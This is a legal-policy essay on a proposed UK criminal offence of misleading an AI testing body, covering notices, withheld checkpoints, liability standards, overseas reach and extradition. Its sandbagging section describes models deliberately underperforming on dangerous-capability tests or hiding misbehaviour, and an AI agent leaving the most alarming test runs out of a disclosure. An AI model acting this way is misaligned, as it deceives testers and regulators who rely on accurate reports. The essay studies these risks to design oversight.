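Clause 22 puts individuals at greater risk. Anyone who is partly responsible for a company's offence, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, counts as having committed it too. To have a defence, they must show that they did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who honestly passed on a colleague's figures without checking them might lose the defence on the last point alone.

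### A model offence

An offence written for model testing could combine parts of ControlAI's draft with parts of the existing Acts. The following wording is only an illustration:

1. A person commits an offence by giving the testing body false or misleading information in connection with a test, knowing that it is false or misleading or being reckless about this. The same applies to a person who gives the information to someone else, knowing that it will go to the testing body.
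2. A person commits an offence by leaving out of a reply to a testing notice something that the notice requires, knowing of the omission or being reckless about it.
3. The falsehood or omission must be relevant to safety. This means that accurate information could realistically have changed which model the testing body tested, how it ran the tests or what it reported.
4. A person responsible for a reply commits an offence if they learn that it was wrong, or that it needs an update which the notice requires, and knowingly fail to correct it within five working days. If the company will release the model sooner, they must correct it before the release.
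5. A person who knows that a notice requires the company to keep a record commits an offence by deliberately destroying, altering or hiding it, or by knowingly allowing this to happen.
6. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

Lying to the testing body can be a crime even if it hasn't issued a notice, but an omission can be a crime only if a notice has specified what the reply should contain. Precise questions also make lies easier to prove. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked the American film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months, but didn't mention that he had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. In *Bronston v United States* (1973), the US Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because his answer was literally true and the lawyer should have pressed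 him. An offence that covered "misleading" answers would probably have caught Bronston's, but asking him again would still have been simpler.

The relevance test is narrower than the one in the Automated Vehicles Act, which would require a jury to decide what a reasonable observer thinks makes a frontier model safe. A jury is much better placed to decide whether the testers would have run more hacking tests if they had known the true score. Hindsight might affect what the testers say they would have done, so the court should look at the test plan they wrote beforehand.

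A person is reckless only if they take an unreasonable risk. Every competent researcher knows that a test score might be wrong, but reporting a doubtful score along with the doubts is not reckless. ControlAI uses a wider definition in clause 8, for the separate offence of recklessly developing superintelligence. There, a company can be reckless without noticing the risk, if a reasonable company with the same expertise would have considered it properly.

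English courts applied a similar rule to criminal damage until *R v G* (2003). Two boys aged 11 and 12 had set fire to newspapers behind a shop, expecting the fire to burn itself out, and caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because the trial judge had told the jury to ignore what the boys had foreseen. The *R v G* rule is fairer for a crime that could put an engineer in prison. A civil penalty can deal with a company that failed to foresee a risk it should have foreseen.

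With this fault element, the offence doesn't need a due diligence defence. A developer may sometimes have a good reason to withhold something, such as a foreign court order, and it should be able to say so. But that reason doesn't excuse giving the testers something else and pretending it is what they asked for.

Clause 23 of ControlAI's draft would have ministers set up a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution doesn't stop people from reporting accidents. It would protect only those who had taken prescribed precautions. A simpler rule would be enough for the model offence. A company that corrects an honest mistake within five working days faces no sanction, while someone who lied and later admitted it can expect a lighter sentence but not immunity. That deadline is short, but AISI had only three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, so a longer one would often be useless.

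A maximum sentence of two years matches the older Acts, the Online Safety Act and ControlAI's draft, and is above the one-year threshold for extradition from the United States. The five-year maximum in the Automated Vehicles Act would be defensible for a deliberate lie, but sentences rarely come near the maximum, so raising it would probably change little. Prosecutors should be able to take minor cases to magistrates' courts.

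### What counts as withholding a stronger checkpoint?

Suppose a notice orders a company to hand over its strongest checkpoint without saying how to measure strength. In this invented example, the checkpoint saved on 3 March solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks and answers 71 of 100 biology questions correctly, while the one saved on 10 March scores 55 and 64. The earlier one might also reach 58 on the hacking tasks with ten times the token budget. Either could count as the strongest. A company that sends the 3 March checkpoint therefore has a credible defence, even if it chose that one to hide the other, because the prosecutor can't show that its answer was false.

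Withholding is punishable only if the notice says which checkpoints the company must declare, how to measure them and up to what date. A usable notice might read:

> List every checkpoint of the model that you saved between 1 February and 9 a.m. on 16 March that completed a stage of training or went through any dangerous-capability test. For each one, give its date, its hash, and the score, tools and token budget for every run of hacking test H, including runs you discarded. If you have not run test H on a checkpoint, say so.

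The company must then declare the checkpoint from 10 March, and nobody has to decide which of the two is stronger. The testing body can choose from the list, and the company can't truthfully claim that it misunderstood what "strongest" meant.

Only some checkpoints count because a long training run can produce thousands of them, and a complete list would make the few that matter hard to find. The last sentence of the notice covers a company that avoids testing its newest checkpoint so that it has no score to report. The company must still list that checkpoint if it marks the end of a training stage, and the testing body can ask for it.

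The notice needs a cut-off date, because otherwise the company's reply could become false an hour after it is sent. But the company could then wait until 16 March and train a model that is much better at hacking, so the notice should also require an update if a later checkpoint beats the highest declared score by, say, 10 points under the same conditions. The margin has to be larger than the normal variation between repeated runs, or the company would have to report chance differences.

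The notice should also state whether it covers models that the company uses only internally. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the new safeguards to apply during development as well as after release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. That suggests the notice should cover internal models.

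### Seven cases

The table compares two standards for cases where the testing body has sent the notice above, including the rule on updates and an order to keep the test logs. The first, the model offence, requires knowledge or recklessness. The second makes the company liable for any wrong or missing answer, or any missing record, unless it proves due diligence, as in the Automated Vehicles Act. The results and the suggested treatment are analysis that no court, minister or official body has adopted.

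| Conduct | Knowledge or recklessness | Due diligence | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying that a stronger checkpoint exists | Guilty if the person replying knew of it, or suspected it and didn't ask | Company guilty unless it had asked the teams that train and test its models | Crime; civil penalty if careless |
| Training a stronger checkpoint after the test and staying silent | Guilty if someone knowingly missed the deadline for an update | Company guilty unless it had a sound system for sending updates | Crime if deliberate; civil penalty if careless; no sanction if the notice required no update |
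| Reporting scores from weak elicitation | Guilty if the reply knowingly or recklessly left out better runs | Company guilty if it overlooked better runs and can't prove proper checks | Crime if it hid runs; civil penalty if it carelessly missed them; no sanction if it had no better runs and described the test accurately |
| Deleting logs after a notice | Guilty if the person knew of the notice and deleted them or let a timer do so | Company guilty unless it had taken proper steps to stop deletion | Crime; civil penalty if everyone forgot the timer |
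| Supplying a substitute model | Guilty if the person who described it knew or was reckless | Company guilty unless it had properly checked what it sent | Crime; civil penalty for a careless mix-up |
| A model underperforms without its developer knowing | Not guilty | Not guilty if the developer's own statements were accurate | No sanction |
| The developer learns this later and says nothing | Guilty if the notice required it to report the finding and someone knowingly held it back | Company guilty unless it had a sound system for passing findings on | Crime if deliberate; civil penalty if careless; no sanction if the notice didn't cover the finding |

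A knowingly false denial is easiest to prove if the person who wrote the reply had received the newer scores. In practice, a policy team may write the reply while a test team has the scores. Boeing was similar, in that its engineers knew about the software but its pilot spoke to the regulator. A recklessness standard helps because it can cover a head of policy who suspects that better results exist and tells her staff not to ask. She has unreasonably taken the risk that the reply is false.

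Supplying a substitute model is the clearest crime in the table when it is deliberate, but it can easily happen by accident. An engineer might load a compressed version to save computing power. Some AI services pass risky questions to a more cautious model, and somebody might forget to switch this off for the test. A company that had compared the model's hash with the one in its reply and checked the service's settings could readily prove that it had taken care.

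The rule on records would avoid the trouble the FCA had in prosecuting Vishnyak. The prosecutor would have to prove only that an employee knew the notice covered the log and deliberately deleted it. What she thought the log contained and why she deleted it would affect her sentence, but not her guilt. ControlAI's draft has a similar preservation notice in clause 27, but the penalty in clause 30 applies to anyone who breaches the notice without a reasonable excuse, with no mention of intention or knowledge. Forgetting a 30-day deletion timer might therefore be a crime, which seems too harsh.

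Weak elicitation is the hardest conduct to classify. A company that ran test H once, with simple prompts and 10 million tokens, and reports exactly that has told the truth. If it also ran the test with 100 million tokens and left out the higher score, its reply is incomplete and the prosecutor has a straightforward case. The case is harder if the company ran only the 10-million-token test and then wrote that the model "cannot carry out serious attacks".

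That sentence is an opinion, but an opinion can also mislead. In *Smith v Land and House Property Corporation* (1884), a seller described a hotel's tenant as "most desirable" when the tenant was behind with the rent. The Court of Appeal held that someone who knows the facts better than the listener implies that he has reasonable grounds for his opinion. That was a civil case, and a criminal court would want clearer proof of dishonesty. But an employee who had watched the model break into a server the week before would still find it hard to defend that opinion.

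A testing body can avoid much of this argument by doing the elicitation itself. The duty in clause 25 to give whatever technical help is reasonably necessary is a good basis for this. But it is too vague to support a prison sentence, because engineers could sincerely disagree about what help the testers needed. If the company ignored a specific request for a tool or a larger budget, that would be enough for a civil penalty.

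Open refusal isn't in the table because it misleads nobody. After Anthropic withheld a model from AISI in September, the Cabinet Office said that AISI was still working closely with the company (quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*). If Parliament makes testing compulsory, refusal should lead to a daily fine or a bar on release rather than a trial. ControlAI's draft explicitly makes refusal a crime but leaves false answers to be dealt with under the law on obstruction. It should explicitly criminalise false answers instead.

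### Who is responsible when the model itself misleads the tester?

A model may perform worse in a test than it can without anyone having told it to, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do this because it has learned in training that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions, or because it recognises a test and behaves more cautiously. According to Mondaq, AISI's research suggests that cheating could become harder to detect as models become more capable.

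If a model misleads testers without its developer's knowledge, English criminal law has nobody to convict, because a model isn't a legal person and can't commit a crime. Narayan says that in the incidents over the summer of 2026, how the agent went about its task "was decided by the agent alone". A company may still have to pay for damage that its model causes. Laura Gallagher, a disputes lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, says organisations won't be able to avoid responsibility by blaming the technology. She was talking about civil claims, though, and a company can owe compensation without having lied.

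The answer changes if a person planned the deception. The law has long treated someone who uses an innocent agent, such as a small child sent to steal, as having committed the crime personally. A developer that trained its model to hide its hacking skill whenever it detected AISI's software would be in the same position. The prosecutor would rely on the training data and the instructions to staff, and would not need to prove that the model intended anything.

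It would be better to require companies to run particular checks for sandbagging and report the results than to make them liable for any misleading performance unless they proved due diligence. Such liability would encourage companies to look for sandbagging, but nobody yet knows how to rule it out, so a court couldn't say what precautions were reasonable. The testers, who chose and ran the tests, may also have missed it. One check is to give the model a little extra training on similar tasks and see whether its score rises far more than expected. A company would face a civil penalty for skipping the check and would commit a crime if it falsely claimed to have run it.

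A different problem arises if a company uses an AI agent to compile its reply to the notice. Suppose the agent goes through 400 test runs and leaves out the three most alarming, and the head of safety signs the list without reading it. No human has lied, but if she knew of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to conceal misbehaviour and still let a similar model choose the evidence about itself, she could hardly deny being aware of the risk. Whether it was unreasonable to take that risk would depend on what checks she made. A jury might well convict her if she made none, particularly if comparing the list with the company's own test database would have taken ten minutes.

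When a developer learns about sandbagging later, it is hard to decide what counts as learning. Suppose one researcher thinks the model recognised the test, a second thinks it was confused, and their manager asks for another experiment. If the duty were to report sandbagging, none of them would know when the five days began. They would have a clear date if the duty were instead to report any check in which the score rose by 20 points or more. The company could add that it doesn't believe the result, and the testing body could form its own view.

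### Are capability measures too vague for criminal law?

In *R v Rimmington* (2005), the House of Lords said that nobody should be punished under a law unless it is clear enough for them to know beforehand what it forbids. Critics could say that no offence about AI capabilities meets this standard, and they would have good evidence. Society for Computers & Law reports that the first gap on the committee's list is the lack of definitions of unacceptable harms and risk thresholds.

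ControlAI's draft is open to this criticism. It would require developers to take precautions against any "material" improvement in dangerous skills such as hacking. Clause 13 makes an improvement material if a person with relevant expertise would consider it a meaningful increase, on the evidence reasonably available at the time. Two experts could easily disagree about that. Ministers could set thresholds, but these would count as evidence without being conclusive.

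The model offence mostly avoids the problem, because it punishes people for misreporting what they recorded, not for misjudging a model's capabilities. Whether test H produced a score of 55 on 10 March has a definite answer, even if test H is a poor measure of hacking. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, so a notice could eventually refer to a published method.

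The drawback of this precision is that the testing body must know what to ask. If a new model's most dangerous ability is one that nobody has thought to test, a company can answer every question truthfully without disclosing it. The testing body could end the notice by asking whether staff know of any other result that would change the testers' conclusions. This would catch some of these omissions, but the question is much vaguer than the rest of the notice, so a wrong answer should be a crime only if somebody deliberately hid a result. A careless answer probably shouldn't lead even to a civil penalty.

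### Would honest researchers be at risk?

METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. If an accident later showed the model to be very capable, hindsight might lead a jury to mistake a researcher's ordinary judgement in reporting 11 hours for a cover-up.

Requiring proof of knowledge or recklessness gives a researcher considerable protection, because the prosecutor must prove what she thought at the time. Reporting her method protects her better. If she reports a figure of 11 hours, states that it counts cheating as failure, and attaches the other two results, she has misled nobody, whichever figure turns out to be the best guide. A researcher who knows about all three results and sends only the lowest is at risk of prosecution.

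The more serious worry is that staff will report everything for fear of prosecution. UK banks and other businesses send the National Crime Agency more than 800,000 reports of suspected money laundering and terrorist financing a year, partly because their employees can go to prison for failing to report. The Law Commission concluded in 2019 that many of the reports were of poor quality. Excessive reporting could similarly overwhelm a testing body with a few hundred staff. Limiting the duty to listed tests and fixed margins would help, although developers' lawyers would probably still tell them to report more than they need to.

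Companies might also run fewer tests, since they can't be prosecuted for hiding results they don't have. ControlAI's draft would make this more likely, because clause 8 requires courts deciding whether a developer was reckless to consider whether it failed to act on test results. The testing body therefore needs the power to require a minimum set of tests. Companies would still be tempted to skip tests outside that set, which are often the most informative because someone designed them after noticing something odd.

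### Is it fair to make the accused prove due diligence?

Under clause 22, an engineer who has left the company and no longer has access to her emails must prove that she took all reasonable steps. The usual argument for a due diligence standard is that only the company knows what checks it made. That argument is much weaker for her than for a company with a legal department and full records.

The courts have allowed some burdens of this kind and not others. In *Sheldrake v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2004), the House of Lords accepted that a man accused of being drunk in charge of a car could be required to prove that he was unlikely to drive it. In a terrorism case decided with it, the accused faced up to ten years in prison for belonging to a banned organisation. His defence was that he had joined before the ban and taken no part since. Partly because the possible sentence was so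 heavy, the judges held that he had only to raise this defence, and the prosecution then had to disprove it.

It would be fair to put the burden of proof on companies, but only for civil penalties. A company that gave a wrong reply would pay a penalty unless it showed that it had checked properly. This is reasonable because the company chose who checked the figures and can keep a record of the checks at little cost. Nobody would go to prison unless a prosecutor proved what that person knew. Large developers could object that a fine of several hundred million pounds is serious even as a civil penalty, and a tribunal would have to look closely at such a case.

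A weakness of this arrangement is that a careless but honest senior executive escapes personal punishment, whereas a nominated individual under the Automated Vehicles Act might not. Parliament could reasonably decide that someone with a seven-figure salary should accept the risk of being punished for carelessness. If it does, it should limit this liability to one person who has agreed to the role and has the authority to demand the raw logs, and it should set a maximum sentence much lower than five years.

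## Does a UK offence reach a developer outside the UK?

Most of the companies whose models AISI wants to test keep their staff, servers and records in the United States. English courts presume that a criminal offence covers only what people do in England and Wales, unless Parliament has said otherwise. That presumption is harder to apply when someone in one country lies in writing to a tester in another.

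### A false answer sent from San Francisco

The leading case is *R v Smith (Wallace Duncan) (No 4)* (2004). Smith ran a finance business in London and deceived a lender from there, but the money went into an account in New York. In some older cases, courts had considered only where the last element of the crime took place, which would have helped him. The Court of Appeal held that English courts can try a case if "a substantial measure" of the activities making up the crime took place in England, unless another country should deal with it as a matter of comity, the respect that states owe each other's laws and courts.

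Suppose an engineer in San Francisco emails AISI in London that a model scored 5 on a hacking test when it scored 55. An offence of giving false information isn't complete until somebody receives it, which here happens in London, so even the older rule would put the crime in England. In *R v Baxter* (1971), a man in Northern Ireland posted false claims for winnings to football pools companies in Liverpool. The Court of Appeal held that he had attempted the fraud in England, where the letters were to arrive. Comity is unlikely to help the engineer either, since the American law against lying to federal agencies doesn't protect a British one.

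Whether the offence reaches a developer outside the UK could depend on its wording. In *Treacy v Director of Public Prosecutions* (1971), a man posted a blackmail letter from the Isle of Wight to a woman in West Germany. The House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that he had "made" his demand in England when he posted it. By the same reasoning, an engineer who sends a false statement from San Francisco might "make" it there. The Competition Act's wording about providing information is therefore a safer model than the Health and Safety at Work Act's, which uses "make". For fraud, the Criminal Justice Act 1993 removes the doubt by treating a message sent to England from abroad as a communication in England.

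Other conduct in a model test may have no substantial part in England. If the engineer deletes a log from a server in Oregon, the only effect in London is that AISI never sees it. A court might say that the company failed to deliver the log in London, where it was due, but failing to comply is a different offence from destroying a record. The government announced in 2024 that AISI would open an office in San Francisco. A lie told to a tester there happens entirely in California, even if the tester then repeats it to colleagues in London.

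### How Parliament extends an offence abroad

Parliament can extend an offence to conduct abroad by adding a few words to the statute. The law against torture, for example, applies to torture in the United Kingdom "or elsewhere". The Online Safety Act does much the same for its information offences, so a manager who knowingly sends Ofcom a false answer from California can't use her location as a defence.

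The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review and block takeovers. Its offences, which include giving ministers false information, can cover conduct abroad. But ministers can demand information from somebody outside the UK only if that person has one of the UK connections listed in the Act, such as being a British national, carrying on business in the UK or buying a company there.

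Section 19(4) of the Automated Vehicles Act, by contrast, allows a notice to name an employee who has no UK connection apart from working for the company. The Department for Transport could therefore name a braking engineer in Arizona in an interview notice, even if she has never visited Britain and doesn't know that her employer has applied for authorisation here. Naming her doesn't settle whether she would commit a crime by ignoring the notice in Arizona. A court might infer that Parliament meant the offence to apply to her, because otherwise there would be little point in naming her, but it might also want clearer wording before holding someone in her position criminally liable.

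The offences of lying to the testing body and destroying records should apply to conduct "in the United Kingdom or elsewhere". This would not be unfair to foreign engineers, because the prosecutor would have to prove that the engineer knew the information was going to the testing body or that a notice covered the record. The power to send notices should depend on a connection to the UK, most obviously that the developer supplies its models there or plans to. Clause 38 of ControlAI's draft bill instead excludes activity wholly abroad, so the bill would not cover an engineer who deleted a log in Oregon.

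### When does a demand for documents bind a foreign company?

Two appeal rulings three years apart appear to give opposite answers. In 2017 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) was investigating Kellogg Brown and Root Ltd, a British subsidiary of the American engineering company KBR, Inc. The subsidiary handed over some documents but said its parent held others in the US. Officers of the parent then came to London for a meeting, and the SFO gave one of them a notice demanding the parent's documents. KBR, Inc had no UK office and had never traded in the UK.

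The High Court upheld the notice because it thought KBR, Inc had a sufficient connection with the UK. The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *R (on the application of KBR, Inc)* (2021). The Criminal Justice Act 1987, which created the power, didn't say that it applied to foreign companies' documents abroad, and the judges thought that adding a "sufficient connection" test would amount to rewriting the Act. The SFO argued that it couldn't investigate international fraud properly without the power. The court replied that Parliament had already provided a way to request evidence from another country's authorities, with safeguards on how the evidence is used. It thought Parliament was unlikely to have built that system and also let the SFO bypass it by threatening foreigners with prosecution. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* says that, outside the UK, the SFO has to use the same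 procedures as everyone else.

In the second case, the CMA opened an investigation in March 2022 into a suspected cartel over the recycling of old cars. It sent notices to the British subsidiaries of BMW and Volkswagen that also demanded documents from their German parents. BMW's British company said it could not get its parent's documents. The parent refused to respond further and said that even voluntary cooperation risked breaking German and EU data protection law. The CMA fined the parent £30,000 plus £15,000 a day, the most the law then allowed. A tribunal cancelled the fine and called the CMA's reading of its powers "aggressively extraterritorial".

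In *CMA v Volkswagen AG & BMW AG* (2024), the Court of Appeal restored the CMA's power. The ban on cartels plainly covers agreements that companies make abroad and carry out in the UK. The judges saw no sign that Parliament wanted the power to investigate cartels to be narrower than the ban, and thought such a limit would give conspirators "a perverse incentive" to meet offshore. Competition cases also lacked a system like the one in KBR for requesting foreign evidence. The CMA had signed a memorandum with the competition authorities of four foreign governments in 2020, but it was an administrative document and the model agreement attached to it had never been used.

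The penalty also differed. Refusing the SFO is a crime, whereas refusing the CMA had been only a civil matter since 2014. The Court of Appeal said earlier cases about criminal sanctions were of little help, because the Competition Act no longer imposed them for refusal, but it counted the civil penalty among the Act's safeguards. Courts seem readier to let authorities demand information across borders when refusal isn't a crime. In *Jimenez* (2019), the court allowed the tax authority to demand information from a UK taxpayer living abroad, and the Supreme Court later distinguished that case from KBR's partly because refusal wasn't a crime in *Jimenez*.

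The CMA won, but its own barrister accepted that a surprise inspection abroad was "out of the question" and that penalties could be hard to enforce against a foreign company. The ruling was also about demands for documents, so it doesn't decide whether a false answer written abroad is a crime. Both car makers appealed, and the UK Supreme Court's case page for *R (on the application of Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft) v Competition and Markets Authority* records the appeal in February 2024 but no judgment. Macfarlanes' *A win for the CMA* explains that a bill then before Parliament would close any gap in the CMA's powers. Parliament passed the bill in May 2024, so the outcome of the appeal matters less than it did.

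A law on frontier testing would probably be closer to the CMA's case than to the SFO's, because it would regulate models built abroad and used in the UK, and there is no international system for requesting a routine pre-release test. It would be closer still if refusal led only to a civil penalty. But Parliament would be unwise to leave the question of overseas reach to a court, since BMW and the CMA spent almost two years arguing about one notice, and a frontier model would be obsolete by then.

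The bill should also say which company in a group has to answer a testing notice. The Court of Appeal also ruled that a notice could bind the whole of BMW, including companies that the British subsidiary didn't control. The judges relied on the word "undertaking", which in competition law means a whole business, however many companies it contains. Most statutes have no such concept. If a testing notice went to an American developer's London sales office, the office could truthfully reply that it had no access to checkpoints or test logs. Google DeepMind is easier to reach because it is a British company, and British companies can be made to produce documents they keep overseas. But some records of a Gemini model may belong to DeepMind's American parent.

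### Getting evidence from the United States

When a developer refuses to produce a document or is suspected of producing a false one, prosecutors usually seek other evidence through mutual legal assistance, in which one country's authorities collect evidence at another's request. For evidence in the US, a British prosecutor or judge sends a letter to the Department of Justice, which can ask a federal court to order a company to hand over files or a witness to give evidence. The procedure requires an existing criminal investigation or prosecution, so a testing body can't use it to find out whether a model is dangerous.

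Requests to the United States for evidence are also slow, and took about ten months on average according to a 2013 report by a review group appointed by President Obama. For private messages, an American judge will normally require probable cause, a higher standard than the suspicion that starts a British investigation. The treaty also lets the US government refuse a request that would harm its security or other essential interests. A government that wanted to keep a model from British testers might well decide that handing over the test logs would harm those interests.

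The UK-US Data Access Agreement, in force since October 2022, is much faster. It lets British authorities send an order to an American communications or cloud company, for example to get a suspect's emails, without going through the Department of Justice. However, it covers only serious crime, defined as offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison. If the offence of misleading a testing body had a two-year maximum, like the offences in the Online Safety Act and the three older Acts, the agreement would not cover it.

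Raising the maximum sentence to three years would help in only a few cases. The agreement doesn't let British authorities target American citizens, American companies or anyone located in the United States, so they couldn't use it against the engineer in San Francisco or her employer, whatever the maximum. A longer maximum would help prosecutors pursue a British manager in London who discussed the false answer in a Gmail account. With a two-year maximum, they would have to request those emails through mutual legal assistance or find them on his phone. That is a disadvantage, but it affects few of the likely suspects and seems a poor reason to raise the maximum for everyone.

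A testing body can avoid much of the difficulty by getting its evidence before any dispute. If a developer must deposit the test logs and a sealed copy of the checkpoint in the UK at the time of the test, a prosecutor can later obtain them with an ordinary British court order. Developers would object, with some reason, to leaving an unreleased model's weights in another country, because the weights would be very valuable to thieves. Both sides might accept depositing the logs and the checkpoint's hash in London and the sealed checkpoint with an independent custodian in America, though the prosecutor would then need American help to open the checkpoint.

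### The White House request

In September 2026 the US government gave OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to refuse AISI access to their newest models. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, asked them to withhold the models until US authorities had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which cites a Politico report. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". But AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that month, which is hard to reconcile with such a policy unless the US had finished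 its review first.

The arrangement lasted only a few weeks. In October Narayan said the government had worked with Washington and the developers to retain AISI's access, including at a gathering of AI companies with the King at Dumfries House in Scotland (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph, says the White House changed its mind after Narayan lobbied for the change. When asked whether it would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express).

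Reports differ on how firm the September measure was. Mint and Business Standard describe a request, NDTV Profit describes a policy that required White House approval, and LBC calls it a ban. None of the four mentions a legal order. An earlier measure was binding. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to block access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5.21 p.m., gave no details of the security concern and forced the company to switch both models off for all customers. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. It thought the order unjustified but obeyed it. According to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government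 standoff* (2026), the government relaxed the controls at the end of June, and the models came back about two weeks after the order.

If a compulsory UK test had been due that fortnight, Anthropic could not have complied with both governments. Wilfully breaking US export controls carries up to 20 years in prison, which outweighs any fine a British regulator is likely to impose. Punishing a company for failing to do what its own country's law forbids would be useless and unfair. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as an escalation in the American use of export controls on AI (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*), so the conflict could well recur.

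### Should obeying one's own government be an excuse?

Other countries have long had laws, known as blocking statutes, to stop their companies from answering foreign demands for information. A French law of 1968, strengthened in 1980, makes it a crime to send commercial or technical information abroad for use as evidence in foreign proceedings, except through official channels. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval, which might one day matter for a test of a DeepSeek model. Britain's own blocking statute, the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, lets ministers forbid a company in Britain to hand over commercial documents to a foreign authority. It was largely a response to American competition cases.

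English courts don't treat such laws as an automatic excuse. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2019), an Iranian bank suing the Treasury said that Iranian law prevented it from disclosing its customers' details. The Court of Appeal held that a judge could order disclosure anyway, after weighing the importance of the documents against the actual risk that the bank would be prosecuted in Iran. Judges outside France have rarely accepted the French law as an excuse under this test, because prosecutions are so uncommon. The best-known conviction, in 2007, led to a €10,000 fine for a lawyer.

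The same test would separate the two American measures. The June order was binding, specific and backed by heavy penalties. If the September measure was only a request, OpenAI and Anthropic faced no legal penalty for refusing, and complying was their choice. A developer that depends on the US government for contracts, permits and goodwill may not feel free to refuse. But if a request were enough to excuse a developer, a company that wanted to avoid testing could ask a friendly official to send one. A regulator could still take the pressure into account when setting a fine.

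A fair rule would excuse a developer from the civil penalty for refusing a test only to the extent that a legally binding order forbade it to comply. For example, a company that can't give foreigners access to a model may still be able to list the model's checkpoints and their scores. The developer should have to tell the testing body about the order promptly or, if the order is secret, say that it isn't free to explain. It should also have to apply for any licence or exemption that its own country's law offers. It should lose the excuse if it requested the order to avoid the test.

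A foreign order should not excuse a developer for lying to AISI. The two American measures required developers to withhold models, but neither is reported to have required them to deceive anyone. Telling AISI "we can't give you this model" is not a crime under the model offence, with or without a foreign order. But a company misleads the testers if it says a model isn't finished while American customers are using it, and it could comply with the American measures without saying that.

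If the law barred untested models from the UK market, the bar could apply even when a developer had a good excuse and nobody deserved a fine, because its purpose is to protect the public rather than punish the company. Otherwise any foreign government could exempt its own developers from British testing by sending them a letter that served as an excuse. The bar would also disadvantage British users, who would have to wait for a model that Americans already had. If the model was good at finding security flaws, the delay could leave British systems less well defended, so ministers would need the power to lift the bar in particular cases.

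## Could a foreign executive be brought to trial?

An executive who lied to a British testing body and then stayed in the United States would probably never stand trial in England. Extradition for such a lie may be legally possible, but the US Secretary of State can refuse any request, and President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails on AI. A prosecutor would have a better chance of convicting the company, or of having the executive arrested while they are travelling in Europe.

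Suppose Parliament has passed the model offence and extended it to conduct abroad. A vice-president in San Francisco reads that her company's new AI model scored 55 on a hacking test. She signs a reply to the testing body in London that gives the score as 5.

### From a charge in London to a hearing in California

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most prosecutions in England and Wales, would first need a realistic prospect of convicting the executive and would have to think a prosecution was in the public interest. According to the CPS's *Extradition*, prosecutors should also be ready for trial before they ask another country to extradite a suspect, and should consider whether the seriousness of the offence and the likely sentence justify the request.

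Those conditions would stop many cases. To be ready for trial, the prosecutor must already have the messages showing that the vice-president had read the true score, and those messages are in California. The likely sentence is also an obstacle. People convicted of obstructing or deceiving HSE have mostly paid fines of a few thousand pounds or less, and an executive with no criminal record might well get a suspended sentence for one false answer. The CPS would be much more willing to act if the lie had hidden a danger that later hurt somebody.

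The Home Office would send the extradition request to Washington through diplomatic channels, and officials at the U.S. State and Justice Departments would check it before a judge saw it. If Britain wanted an urgent arrest, the State Department's manual would allow these officials to question the strength of the case or whether the crime was extraditable.

The extradition treaty between the UK and the US dates from 2003. The conduct must be punishable by a year or more in prison in both countries, and Britain must give a reasonable basis for believing that the suspect committed the offence, according to a State Department summary in the U.S. Senate's *Extradition Treaty with United Kingdom* (2004). The vice-president's American citizenship wouldn't protect her, because the US extradites its own nationals, although many countries refuse to, according to Arnold & Porter's *International Extradition*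 (2020).

A federal judge in California would then hold a hearing to decide whether there is probable cause and whether the offence falls within the treaty. An English jury would decide guilt. The vice-president could not appeal in the ordinary way, but she could ask another court to review her detention. That review is narrow but can be slow. In *Peters v. Egnor* (1989), the Tenth Circuit, a US appeal court, ruled on the extradition of a man who had been arrested two years earlier on a British warrant.

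### Is it a crime in America to lie to a British tester?

Dual criminality means that the US extradites people only for conduct that is also a crime under US law. The obvious equivalent is the federal false statements law, but it covers only matters within the jurisdiction of the US government. Read literally, it would not cover the vice-president's lie.

The British side would ask the judge to imagine the same lie told to an American agency. The treaty gives this argument some support, because under it judges must disregard elements of American offences that are "jurisdictional only", such as use of the mails or transport between states, which serve only to make a crime federal. In *United States v. Yermian* (1984), a man had lied on a security form he gave his employer, a defence contractor, and claimed not to know that the form would go to the Defense Department. The Supreme Court held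 that prosecutors did not have to prove he knew, because the law's reference to federal agencies was jurisdictional.

The vice-president's lawyers would reply that the reference does more than that, because Congress chose to protect the American government from lies, and the identity of the victim is arguably the whole point of the offence. No American court seems to have settled this question for a lie to a foreign regulator. Britain probably has the better argument, but it could easily lose.

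*Peters* gives some support for extradition. Frank Peters was raising money for a floppy disk factory in Wales, and the investors he allegedly misled included a Welsh government agency. A bank had agreed to guarantee a £2.5 million loan to the company only if the company kept the same sum on deposit, leaving it far less to spend. Peters didn't tell the investors about this condition, and he was also accused of inventing board minutes to satisfy the bank. The Tenth Circuit allowed his extradition for theft and forgery, although the closest American law to the theft charges was about selling securities. It was enough that the two countries' laws were aimed at "the same basic evil". However, Peters wanted the investors' money, so the court did not have to decide whether a lie that only interferes with an official's work would be enough.

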